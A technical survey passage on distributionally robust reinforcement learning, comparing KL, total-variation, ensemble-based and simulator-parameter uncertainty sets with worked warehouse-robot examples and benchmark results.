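KL sets are harder because the worst row multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that grows as the value of the next state falls, which also magnifies any error in a small probability. At radius 0.5 in the example, the probability of the second state rises from 0.2 to 0.66. The first KL bound has an exponential factor of about 22,000 at $\gamma=0.9$, and the bound goes to infinity as the radius shrinks, although the problem then turns into ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues remove both the factor and the divergence.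 For radii below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$, their bound equals the non-robust one.

Once the radius $\rho$ reaches $\ln(1/p_{\min})$, the KL set includes a distribution that puts all the probability on the worst next state that the nominal kernel allows. In the example this happens at $\ln 5\approx1.61$. The required number of samples is then of order $SA/p_{\min}$ and no longer depends on $\varepsilon$, because the learner only has to find out which next states are possible, not their exact probabilities.

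Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which hold for every algorithm. With $p_{\min}=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors for radii below 0.01 and above 1, and differ by at most a factor of about 3 in between. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.001, they differ by a factor of about 300 near $\rho=0.1$, and nobody knows which bound is closer to the truth there.

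None of these rates gives a practical sample size. For the warehouse with $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=1$ and 90% confidence, Panaganti and Kalathil's total variation theorem requires about 43 million draws per pair. Their experiments used far fewer. In one, a gambler bets on coin flips until she has 100 dollars or nothing, and the nominal coin lands heads with probability 0.6. They tried 100, 500 and 3,000 draws per pair. With enough draws, the learned policy closely followed the exact robust one. When they lowered the probability of heads, the non-robust policy's share of wins dropped sharply, while the robust policy's dropped less.

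### Double pessimism

With a generative model, one can make the estimation error small by drawing more samples. A fixed dataset offers no such remedy, so an algorithm has to guard against estimation error and deployment change together. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this with two nested minima:

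$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\hat{\mathcal C}}\ \min_{\tilde P\in\Phi(P)}R(\pi,\tilde P).$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal C}$ is a confidence region computed from the data, and $\Phi(P)$ is the set of kernels within a chosen radius of the kernel $P$. The outer minimum accounts for possible error in the estimate of the nominal kernel, and the inner minimum accounts for possible differences between the nominal system and the deployed one.

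Blanchet and colleagues build $\hat{\mathcal C}$ around the kernel that makes the data most likely. The set contains every kernel whose squared L1 distance from that one, averaged over the recorded state-action pairs, is below a threshold. The threshold falls roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories.

Suppose the earlier row $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$ is now an estimate and, for simplicity, that the data guarantee a total variation error of at most 0.05 for this row. With $\rho=0.1$, the two minima together allow a distance of 0.15, and the worst-case mean is 7.5. As data accumulate, the worst-case mean rises towards 8, not 9, because the chosen radius stays at 0.1.

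For KL sets, the outer minimum also brings back next states that are missing from the data by chance. For example, the row $(0.75, 0.2, 0.05)$ is within 0.05 of the estimate, and a KL set of radius 3 around that row includes the distribution with all its probability on the third state.

By the theorem, the gap to the best robust policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. In the tabular case, with a total variation set and episodes of $H$ steps, the gap is of order $H^2\sqrt{C\,S^2A/n}$, ignoring logarithms. Blanchet and colleagues' general bound for KL sets contains a factor exponential in $H$. They note that in the tabular case a dependence on the smallest transition and visit probabilities can replace this factor.

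The same method works for some models with too many states to list. In a factored model, the state consists of several variables, each of which depends on only a few others. Ten three-valued variables give 59,049 states, but if each depends on two variables, the relevant count in the bound is $10\times3^3=270$.

The coefficient $C$ measures data coverage. The data must include the states and actions that the best robust policy would meet under any kernel in the set around $P^0$. It need not include those that only other policies would meet. A KL set adds no states beyond those the policy would meet under $P^0$, because it allows no transition that $P^0$ rules out. A total variation set can contain a kernel under which the robot falls into a pit that it never entered in the data, in which case $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

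### Learning from offline data alone

Double pessimism is a general method, but its nested minima can be hard to compute. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a more direct algorithm for total variation sets, called robust fitted Q-iteration. It learns the robust value of each state-action pair with a function such as a neural network, without estimating the kernel.

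At first sight this looks impossible, as the robust update takes a minimum over many kernels and the data come from only one. Duality, a standard way to rewrite a constrained minimum as a maximum over an auxiliary number $\eta$, removes the other kernels:

$$\min_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(q,P^0(s,a))\le\rho}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\sum_{s'}P^0(s,a,s')\min\{V(s'),\eta\}-\rho\big(\eta-\min_{s''}V(s'')\big)\Big\}.$$

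The right-hand side contains only an average under $P^0$, which one can estimate from recorded next states. In the running example the best $\eta$ is 10, and the formula gives $9-0.1\times10=8$, as before.

Each round of the algorithm fits two functions. The first gives a good $\eta$ for every state and action, and the algorithm uses it to compute a robust target for each recorded transition. The algorithm then fits the second, the value function, to those targets by least squares.

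The last term of the formula depends on the lowest value over all states, which cannot be found in practice when the model is very large. Panaganti and colleagues therefore assume a fail state, which gives no reward and which the system never leaves, such as when a robot has fallen over and cannot get up. Since rewards are never negative, the fail state's value of 0 is the lowest possible.

This assumption also solves the problem of the pit. The worst kernel in a total variation set moves probability to the fail state, whose value is known without data, and otherwise uses only next states that the nominal kernel allows. Panaganti and colleagues therefore require coverage only under $P^0$, though they require it for every policy, not just the best robust one. They also assume that the function class can nearly represent the result of any robust update. Under these conditions, they prove that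 the learned policy is close to the best robust one.

### Learning by interaction

A learner that acts in the nominal environment collects its own data, but unlike a learner with a generative model, it cannot choose which state to sample from. Suppose a fall has nominal probability 0.001 and the total variation radius is 0.1. The worst-case kernel makes falls about a hundred times as frequent, so the robust value depends heavily on how well the policy recovers from them. However, the learner can practise recovering only about once in a thousand attempts, or never if the nominal probability is zero.

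Theorems for this setting therefore include a measure of how hard exploration is. Huang and colleagues report that Ghosh and colleagues (2026) state guarantees for general classes of value functions in terms of robust Bellman–Eluder complexity, which adapts a standard measure of how much exploration a class requires.

Huang and colleagues combine a fixed dataset with interaction. They fit a generative model of the next state once, to offline transitions, and use it as the centre for all four kinds of set. In each round, they run the current policy in the nominal environment, keep the states and actions it encounters, and generate the next states from the fitted model. Their error bounds separate the error of the fitted centre from the other errors.

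Their theorems assume that no policy along the way visits any region more than a fixed multiple of that region's share of the offline data. They also assume that the nominal probability density of the next state is above a positive constant everywhere in the state space. The next state can then fall in any region, whatever the current state and action, so KL and total variation sets no longer differ over unseen next states. The density assumption is strong for a physical robot, which cannot cross a warehouse in one time step.

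### Removing implausible kernels

Total variation sets have the opposite fault, because they let the robot cross the warehouse in one step. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object to such kernels in the closely related R-contamination set. Its rows have the form $(1-R)\,p+R\,q$, where $p$ is the nominal row and $q$ is any distribution, so with probability $R$ the system can move to any state.

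In one example, a grid has a cliff along one edge. Under the R-contamination set, the worst next state is the cliff, even for squares far from it, so the robust Bellman equation subtracts the same amount everywhere. This constant gives the agent no reason to avoid the edge because it doesn't change which action is best. The robust policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy for a smaller discount factor, $\gamma(1-R)$.

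Hwang and Hong restrict $q$ to neighbours, the states that the nominal kernel can reach from the current state under at least one action. For a reward-maximising agent with values $V$, the equation becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'}P^0(s,a,s')V(s')+\gamma R\min_{s'\in\mathcal N_s}V(s'),$$

where $\mathcal N_s$ is the set of neighbours of $s$. Now only squares next to the cliff carry its penalty. In the running example with $R=0.1$, the original set gives a worst-case mean of 8.1. The reduced set gives 8.6 if no action leads from the current state to the third state, and 8.1 if some other action does. It thus allows some transitions that a KL set excludes, such as slipping sideways off a path while trying to walk straight on.

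The algorithm also learns the neighbours from data, adding each next state it observes during training to the current state's list. Hwang and Hong prove that the number of samples it needs is of the same order as known bounds for ordinary Q-learning, provided that the training policy keeps visiting every state-action pair and that each list includes the worst neighbour. The second condition is harder to guarantee, since the worst neighbour may rarely occur.

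For large state spaces, where such lists take too much memory, a second, pessimistic agent learns to seek the highest cost. It starts each step from the main agent's state, and the state it reaches serves as the worst neighbour. On three simulated robots, training took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as with the standard algorithm.

In the cliff test, the agent trained with ordinary Q-learning walked along the edge, while those trained with Hwang and Hong's two methods took a safer path. The agent trained on the full R-contamination set failed to learn a robust path, as expected from the discount argument. In tasks with continuous states, the new methods obtained more reward than the competing methods under some, but not all, of the changes to actions and parameters.

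One of Hwang and Hong's checks makes those later results harder to interpret. When they replaced the trained pessimistic agent with one that picked a neighbour at random, performance stayed about the same. They take this as a sign that the reduced set is stable. It also suggests that in these tasks the benefit came from considering nearby states, and that finding the worst of them mattered little.

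The reduction assumes that transitions impossible in training stay impossible at deployment. This is reasonable for a drone in a gust of wind, which can only drift to a nearby position in one step. The assumption fails if the real system can make a transition that never occurs in the nominal environment under any action.

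## Sets built from learned dynamics models

A count-based set needs a system that returns to the same states many times. A warehouse robot whose position and speed are real numbers almost never does. Each recorded state-action pair then has one visit and every other pair has none, so the radius formula allows every next-state distribution for every pair. Dividing the states into cells helps only when the state has few variables. For a four-legged robot with 45 state variables, splitting each variable into two ranges gives about 35 trillion cells.

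A neural network can instead predict the next state for pairs that are absent from the data. Given a state and an action, it outputs a mean and a variance for each variable of the next state, which together define a Gaussian distribution $p_\psi(s'\mid s,a)$. Training adjusts the network's weights $\psi$ to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible, which means maximising

$$\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal D}\ln p_\psi(s'\mid s,a)$$

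over the dataset $\mathcal D$. Records of braking at 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second then also shape the prediction at 1.1. (A network can also learn only the correction to a simulator's prediction.) At 3 metres per second, far from any record, the network still outputs a precise-looking distribution, and no visit count warns the builder.

Policies trained in a learned dynamics model tend to reach situations that the model predicts wrongly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising predicted return favours actions whose return the model overestimates. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can take a corner at 3 metres per second, the policy learns to take corners at that speed.

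### Using an ensemble as the set

An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and usually with the data in a different order. Where records are dense, all the networks must fit the same transitions and their predictions nearly coincide. Elsewhere, nothing in the training ties them together. The textbook measures their disagreement by the average squared distance from their mean prediction:

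$$u(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|f_m(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\big\|^2,$$

where $f_m$ is the next state that member $m$ predicts and $\bar f$ is the average over the $M$ members.

To turn the ensemble into an uncertainty set, let the allowed rows for each pair be the members' predicted distributions:

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\{\,p_1(\cdot\mid s,a),\ \dots,\ p_M(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\}.$$

Foffano's master's thesis, *REAL Reinforcement Learning* (2022), explicitly defines the set in this way. He used three members and trained a second network as an adversary that picks which member produces each transition.

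The set is rectangular, so each state-action pair can use a different ensemble member, and the set contains many more kernels than the ensemble has members. With three members and ten state-action pairs, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations, only three of which are trained models. Members can also be mixed when they are chosen at random instead of as the worst case. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that drawing a new member at every step gives different trajectories from keeping one member for a whole episode. If the members differ in the robot's effective weight, only the second method keeps that weight constant.

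### Robust Regularized Policy Iteration

*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete algorithm, RRPI, on such a set. RRPI first trains the Gaussian models, then alternates between evaluating and improving a policy.

The evaluation step updates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a good policy afterwards:

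$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\,\min_{m}\ \mathbb E_{s'\sim p_m}\Big[\alpha\ln\mathbb E_{a'\sim\mu}\,e^{Q(s',a')/\alpha}\Big].$$

The reference policy $\mu$ is a slightly older copy of the current policy. The expression in large brackets is a softened maximum over the next action. It is close to the highest value among the actions $\mu$ might take when $\alpha$ is small, and close to their average value when $\alpha$ is large. The algorithm computes the expectation of this softened maximum under every member and keeps the lowest.

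Suppose that for gentle braking, which the data cover well, three ensemble members give next-state values of 9.1, 9.0 and 8.9. The minimum is 0.1 below the average. For a fast corner, which the data cover poorly, they might give 9.5, 8.5 and 4.0, and the minimum is 3.3 below the average. The spread of the members therefore determines the penalty for poor coverage, and nobody has to choose a radius.

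The improvement step moves the policy towards

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \mu(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha},$$

which makes actions with high worst-case values more likely but keeps the new policy close to the reference. Then the reference catches up and the cycle repeats. Lin and colleagues prove that the evaluation step converges and that, if each round finds the exact optimum, the policy's lowest return over the set never falls from one round to the next. Both results take the set as given, so they hold equally for an ensemble that misses the true kernel.

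RRPI was tested on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets recorded from simulated robots. Three robots have six datasets each, ranging from random movement to expert control. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert one. The closest competitor, PMDB, is also built on an ensemble. Guo, Shao and Geng presented it in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022).

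| Robot | RRPI, average score | PMDB, average score | Datasets where RRPI scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 77.5 | 81.6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hopper | 97.7 | 96.4 | 5 of 6 |
| Walker2d | 92.0 | 86.5 | 5 of 6 |
| All | 89.1 | 88.2 | 11 of 18 |

RRPI's lead over PMDB in the overall average comes entirely from one Walker2d dataset, on which RRPI scored 96.4 and PMDB 79.9. Without that dataset, both average 88.6. Lin and colleagues took PMDB's scores from the original paper, so the two methods used separately trained ensembles. They suggest that the worst-case objective handles extreme changes in the transitions better, but D4RL evaluates policies in the same simulator that produced the data, so it tests only protection against limited data, not changes in the transitions.

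Their ablation is better evidence that taking the minimum helps. When they replaced the lowest-value member with a randomly chosen one, the score fell on all 18 datasets, by a median of about 10% and by as much as 72%. Scores also varied more between training runs on every dataset.

Lin and colleagues also tracked value and disagreement along the policy's trajectories during training. Spikes in disagreement coincided with sharp drops in $Q$, and the policy gradually moved away from those regions. Taking the minimum should have this effect, because models that disagree usually imply different values and the update keeps the lowest. They did not compare disagreement with the models' actual error, so it is unclear whether the policy avoided the regions where the models were inaccurate.

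### The lowest value or the second-lowest

PMDB starts from a belief, a probability distribution over possible kernels, which in the experiments was uniform over the ensemble. At every step the algorithm draws $N=10$ candidate models from the belief, ranks them by the expected value of the next state, and uses the second-lowest ($k=2$). Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a reweighted belief, in which models about one ninth of the way up the ranking get the most weight.

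They objected that the usual robust objective depends on a single worst kernel, however unlikely that kernel is. Like Petrik and Russell, they also argued that a set fixed in advance can make the policy more cautious than its confidence level requires.

The next table gives PMDB's estimate of its score, then its actual score, on the three datasets recorded from half-trained policies.

| Candidate used, out of ten | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
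|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 91.6, actual 106.2 | 33.3, actual 82.6 | 63.1, actual 70.7 |
| Second-lowest | 105.2, actual 106.8 | 77.2, actual 94.2 | 67.3, actual 75.6 |
| Third-lowest | 106.6, actual 90.8 | 82.5, actual 105.1 | 70.1, actual 77.3 |

On Walker2d the lowest candidate was far too pessimistic. On Hopper the third-lowest was not pessimistic enough, and the estimate exceeded the actual score, which also varied widely between runs. No single choice was best for all three robots. RRPI, which always takes the lowest member, scored 97.5 on the same Walker2d dataset, while PMDB scored 82.6 with its lowest candidate. The rank of the chosen model therefore only partly explains the results, and differences in the ensembles or in other details of the algorithms must explain the rest.

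Guo and colleagues ran a similar analysis of disagreement but got a different result. Early in training, disagreement along the policy's trajectories fell sharply while values rose. Later, both rose. They conclude that the policy first moved into the region covered by the data and then moved out of it, relying on the models' ability to generalise. On HalfCheetah, the policy scored 75.6, while the best trajectory in the dataset scored 45.0. An ensemble method can thus do much better than its data, but it does so by visiting states where the data give the models the least support.

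### Penalised rewards and adversarial models

Two earlier methods use the same kind of model differently. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, leave the learned kernel alone and subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

The difference between a policy's return in the model and its real return equals $\gamma$ times the discounted sum of errors in the expected value of the next state, taken over the state-action pairs the policy visits in the model. Each error is at most a constant $c$ times the distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. If $u$ is at least that distance for every pair, and $\lambda=\gamma c$, the policy's penalised return in the model can't exceed its real return. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and the L1 distance, $\lambda$ is 9, so an L1 error of 0.1 leads to a penalty of 0.9, almost the maximum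 reward for one step.

In practice, such a $u$ is unavailable, so Yu and colleagues estimate the error with a heuristic based on the networks' predicted variance. The lower bound is not guaranteed to hold with this heuristic.

A penalty on disagreement also applies when the disagreement doesn't affect the value. If the ensemble members disagree about whether the robot stops two or five centimetres from a shelf, and both positions are worth 9, the minimum over the members is still 9, but the penalty lowers it. Guo and colleagues make this argument against MOPO and MOReL, which ends the episode with a low reward when disagreement passes a threshold.

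Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, go the other way and train the model itself as the adversary. Its loss function is

$$w\,V^{\pi}_{\psi}-\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\ln p_\psi(s'\mid s,a)\big],$$

where $V^\pi_\psi$ is the policy's value in the model and $w$ is a small weight. Minimising the second term keeps the model accurate on the recorded transitions, and minimising the first makes it as unfavourable as possible to the current policy. Training alternates between the policy and the model.

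Like Blanchet and colleagues' confidence region, the set behind this loss puts a threshold on the average distance over the recorded pairs, so it allows any next-state distribution for a pair absent from the data. In theory, this set contains the true kernel with high probability. However, the algorithm replaces the threshold with the fixed weight $w$, which Rigter and colleagues set to either 0 or 0.0003 for each dataset by testing the policies in the real environment. On some datasets, the best weight was 0, which removes the adversary.

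RAMBO's scores on twelve D4RL datasets totalled 826, compared with 694 without adversarial training and 413 for MOPO. In AntMaze, where a robot must navigate a maze, RAMBO totalled only 67, while the best model-free method reached 378.

Newer methods have outperformed both. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, RAMBO averages 68.0 over the 18 datasets, about 20 points below PMDB and RRPI. MOPO's way of measuring uncertainty is still in use, though. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows it for games with several players, measuring uncertainty as the largest difference between any two ensemble members' predictions.

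### What a few models can leave out

No theorem gives the probability that a set built from a handful of trained networks contains the true kernel, and even a very favourable assumption gives a weak guarantee. If, for one state-action pair, the true next-state value were another draw from the same distribution as the ensemble members' values, it would be lower than all $M$ of them with probability $1/(M+1)$. That is 17% for five members and 9% for ten. A 95% guarantee for this single pair would take 19 members.

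The number of members therefore controls the size of the set, as a radius would. Guo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed rank $k$, the value falls as the number of candidates grows. If the members' values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest lies on average $0.85\sigma$ below the mean with three members, $1.16\sigma$ with five and $1.54\sigma$ with ten. $\sigma$ depends on how much the starting weights, the order of the data and any shared layers let the networks differ, none of which is a property of the robot.

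The true kernel can also lie between the members. One network might predict that the robot passes to the left of a pillar and another that it passes to the right. Both predictions have a high value, and the set omits the collision that lies between them. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) raise this objection to any finite list of candidate models, and add that relying on the most extreme models can make training unstable or too cautious.

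They also criticise the related shortcut of drawing $m$ next states from a model and keeping only the worst, because a KL set permits this only if its radius is at least $\ln m$, or 2.3 for ten samples. They propose weighting each sampled next state by $e^{-\eta V(s')}$ instead, with $\eta$ chosen so that the weighted distribution's KL divergence from the original samples equals the set's radius.

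The ensemble members may also make the same errors. If the data contain no wet floors, every network may predict dry braking everywhere, and the minimum over them offers no protection. More data brings the networks closer together, but if they all lack an important variable, such as the condition of the brakes, they converge on a wrong prediction. Their spread also does not represent later changes to the system that produced the data, unless the builder trains them on data from several different machines.

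### How well disagreement tracks error

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compares ensemble disagreement with true prediction error in RWM-U, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. RWM-U has five ensemble members and penalises the reward by their disagreement, as MOPO does. The data were ten 20-second recordings with 45 state variables.

Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, where 1 would be a perfect match. It ranked the errors better than the number of steps ahead did.

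The disagreement was far too small. If the standard deviation were accurate and the errors Gaussian, the true value would lie within one standard deviation of the mean prediction 68% of the time. In the released model, it did so for 16% of one-step forecasts and 4.6% of 100-step forecasts. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the standard deviation by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps.

Part of the shortfall comes from the design of RWM-U. It feeds the average prediction back to all members after every step, so their differences cannot build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. The members also share most of their layers and 89% of their weights. Singh therefore trained new ensembles and tested them on held-out recordings. With each member continuing from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps was 42% for five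 members with shared layers and 48% for three fully separate networks, still well below 68%.

These results matter more for an uncertainty set than for a reward penalty. A penalty has a weight $\lambda$ that can make up for a constant error in scale, and a correct ranking is then enough to steer the policy away from the worst regions. RRPI takes the minimum over the members without widening their spread. Five members typically extend only a little more than one standard deviation either side of their mean, so in the released model the true next state would usually lie outside their range in most variables, even after one step. The members' own variances do little to correct this, because RRPI uses only the expected value under each member, which depends mainly on that member's mean.

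Singh studied one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so the effect on performance is unknown. The developers' files don't record which data the released model was trained on. If it was trained on the same ten recordings, the figures at 100 steps are probably too favourable, because Singh's own models looked better calibrated at that length on their training data than on new recordings.

Disagreement may also rank errors well only near the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examines five models, trained from different random seeds, that predict features of future observations. The correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.678 when actions came from a policy for the task, but 0.027 when actions were random. In a follow-up test, the relationship weakened when either the starting situations or the actions moved away from the training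 data. A robust policy depends on the width of the set in these regions far from the data, since elsewhere the members nearly coincide and taking the minimum over them changes little.

As a correction, Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each forecast length on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. For the released model, this brought the share of true values within one standard deviation close to the 68% expected for a Gaussian. At 100 steps, however, only 84% lay within two standard deviations, rather than the expected 95%, because large errors were too common. For Singh's own models, the multipliers gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 tests on recordings not used in training. *The Intervention Gap* tried a different correction, combining disagreement with a score for how close a situation is to the training data. The combination ranked errors better than disagreement alone,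 but it does not determine how wide the set should be.

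## Sets built by varying a simulator's parameters

A physics simulator computes the next state from equations with adjustable constants, such as mass and friction. Changing one constant can change the predicted transitions for every state and action, including those missing from the recorded data.

### From parameters to kernels

Let $\omega$ stand for one setting of the parameters that the builder has chosen to vary, and $\Omega$ for the collection of allowed settings, which may be a range or a list of values for each parameter. With $P_\omega$ as the simulator's kernel at setting $\omega$, the uncertainty set and the training problem are

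$$\mathcal P=\{P_\omega:\ \omega\in\Omega\},\qquad \max_\pi\ \min_{\omega\in\Omega}\ R(\pi,P_\omega).$$

Suppose the warehouse robot brakes with a force of 100 newtons, and the builder lets its mass $m$ vary from 40 to 80 kilograms. At speed $v$ the robot needs $mv^2/200$ metres to stop, which is 0.2 to 0.4 metres at 1 metre per second and 0.8 to 1.6 metres at 2 metres per second. The set is not rectangular, because a robot that stops in 0.2 metres from the lower speed cannot need 1.6 metres from the higher one.

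Such a set is also very thin. In the five-state warehouse model, a kernel has 40 free probabilities. A count-based set allows some error in all of them, whereas varying one simulator parameter produces only a curve through the 40-dimensional space of kernels. The kernel can change a lot, but only along that curve, so the kernel of a robot with play in its gearbox may lie outside the set whatever the robot's mass.

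*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) states the containment assumption explicitly: "the real-world environment is identified with some $\omega^*\in\Omega$". It also assumes that $\omega^*$ stays fixed during an episode, though it may be unknown or differ between episodes. Its examples are a batch of robot arms with small manufacturing differences, and an arm that ages too slowly for the change to matter within one episode.

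### A short list checked at every update

The simplest way to find the worst setting is to try them all, which works if the list is short. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, used three perturbed settings per task, following the design of an earlier algorithm, Robust MPO. The agent acts only in the nominal simulator. At each step, the three perturbed simulators also compute where the same action would have led from the same state. The value update then uses the worst of the four next states:

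$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\,\min_{i=0,\dots,3}V(s'_i).$$

The minimum can fall on a different setting at every step, so the algorithm in effect trains against the smallest rectangular set that contains the listed kernels. In this set, the robot can be light at one step and heavy at the next. Longer lists soon require a lot of computation. With ten values for each of three parameters, every training step would need 1,000 simulator steps.

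Mankowitz and colleagues added a safety constraint. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, for instance when a joint moves too fast, and the policy must solve

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P'\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\beta.$$

The kernel that gives the lowest reward may differ from the one that gives the highest cost, so the algorithm learns separate worst-case value functions for reward ($V$) and cost ($V_C$). It combines them as $V-\lambda V_C$ and raises the weight $\lambda$ whenever the estimated worst-case cost exceeds the threshold $\beta$.

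They tested this on six tasks from the Real-World RL suite, a collection of simulated control problems with options for perturbations and constraints. In each task, the agent balances a pole on a cart or moves a two-legged or four-legged robot. The agents trained with three values of one parameter, such as pole mass or torso length, and were tested on nine or ten other values. The next table gives average results for two underlying learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. Overshoot is how far the average cost exceeds the threshold, and the maximum return is 1,000.

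| Worst case applied to | D4PG return | D4PG overshoot | DMPO return | DMPO overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |
| Cost, with average reward | 723 | 0.12 | not run | not run |

Making the reward robust did almost nothing to reduce overshoot of the constraint. Returns varied by 50 to 90 points between runs, so the differences in overshoot are clearer than the differences in return. Even the best version often broke the constraint, and its average overshoot was about as large as the threshold itself, which was 0.1 or 0.115 in the tasks that the paper describes in detail. Using the average reward over the settings worked nearly as well as using the worst reward, but it did worse when the perturbations were large.

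The agent never follows a perturbed simulator for more than one step, so it gets no practice in states that only a heavier or longer robot would reach. In one walking task, however, the robust versions kept the cost far below the threshold, which Mankowitz and colleagues read as a sign of excessive caution. An adversary that can change the robot's thigh length at every step would encourage such caution.

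### Sampling settings and averaging over them

With more parameters, one can sample settings instead of listing them. EPOpt (Rajeswaran et al., 2017) draws a random setting for each episode and updates the policy only on the episodes with the lowest returns, for example the worst ten of 100. The setting stays fixed within an episode, so the robot's mass cannot change partway through. However, a low return can also come from bad luck in an easy setting, and a harmful setting that is rarely drawn has little influence on the policy.

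Keeping all the episodes instead of the worst tenth gives domain randomisation:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\omega\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(\Omega)}\big[R(\pi,P_\omega)\big].$$

Domain randomisation and robust training can use the same family of kernels but select different policies. Suppose a robot's mass has ten equally likely values. One policy has a return of 10 at nine of them and 0 at the heaviest, while another has a return of 7 at all ten. Domain randomisation selects the first policy because its average return is higher (9 against 7), and robust training selects the second because its worst-case return is higher (7 against 0). With domain randomisation, the real return can therefore be far below the average even when the set contains the true kernel, as happens here if the real robot has the heaviest mass.

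The average depends on how the builder spreads probability over $\Omega$. If the mass is uniform between 40 and 80 kilograms, half of the training robots weigh more than 60. If the reciprocal of the mass is uniform over the same range, only a third do. The minimum over $\Omega$ is the same in both cases. But an average is easy to estimate from random episodes, while a minimum requires a search for the worst setting, and the search can fail.

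The choice of parameter matters even more. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) trained policies on five constrained tasks from the Real-World RL suite and counted how often they stayed within the safety limit in perturbed simulators. Policies trained only in the nominal simulator stayed within it in 51% of cases. Domain randomisation raised this to 76% when training varied the same parameter as the tests, over a range covering half of the test environments, but only to 55% when training varied a different parameter. Their own method, which varies no simulator parameters and instead shifts each recorded next state by about 2% in the most harmful direction, reached 87%.

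### An adversary that learns the worst parameters

Tanabe and colleagues' algorithm, M2TD3, searches a continuous range with gradients. It extends TD3, a standard method for continuous control with two parts: an actor $\mu$, which outputs an action for each state, and a critic, which estimates the action's value. M2TD3 gives the critic the simulator setting as an extra input, so that the critic learns to satisfy

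$$Q(s,a,\omega)=r_\omega(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_\omega}\big[Q(s',\mu(s'),\omega)\big].$$

The same $\omega$ appears on both sides, so each value is for a setting that stays fixed. The actor receives only the state because nobody knows the real robot's setting at deployment.

Let $J(\mu,\omega)$ be the critic's average value over a batch of stored states. At every second training step, the algorithm simultaneously makes a small adjustment to the actor's weights to raise $J$ and a small adjustment to its current guess $\hat\omega$ of the worst setting to lower $J$. An older method, RARL, trains the policy and its adversary in turn, each against the other's latest version. Tanabe and colleagues show with a small example why this can fail. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to maximise $y^2-x^2+\alpha xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimise it. The best replies are $x=\alpha y/2$ and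 $y=-\alpha x/2$, so each full round multiplies $y$ by $-\alpha^2/4$. With $\alpha=3$ and a start at $y=1$, $y$ moves to $-2.25$, then to about 5.1, and keeps growing in size without limit. Small simultaneous steps spiral in to the solution at $x=y=0$.

A single guess $\hat\omega$ is often not enough. When the policy learns to handle low friction, high friction may become the worst case, and a guess that moves in small steps can get stuck between the two. M2TD3 keeps five guesses and trains the actor against the worst of them. It replaces a guess with a random setting if the guess comes too close to another or is the worst of the five less than 5% of the time. In one running-robot task, the worst friction value switched among 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training, and the selected guess roughly followed it.

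The algorithm also chooses the simulator's settings. For the first 100,000 steps it draws them uniformly, so that the critic learns about all of $\Omega$. After that, it draws them near the five guesses, with a spread that narrows until halfway through training. The setting changes only between episodes, which makes M2TD3 easier to use with an existing simulator than a method that compares several settings at each step.

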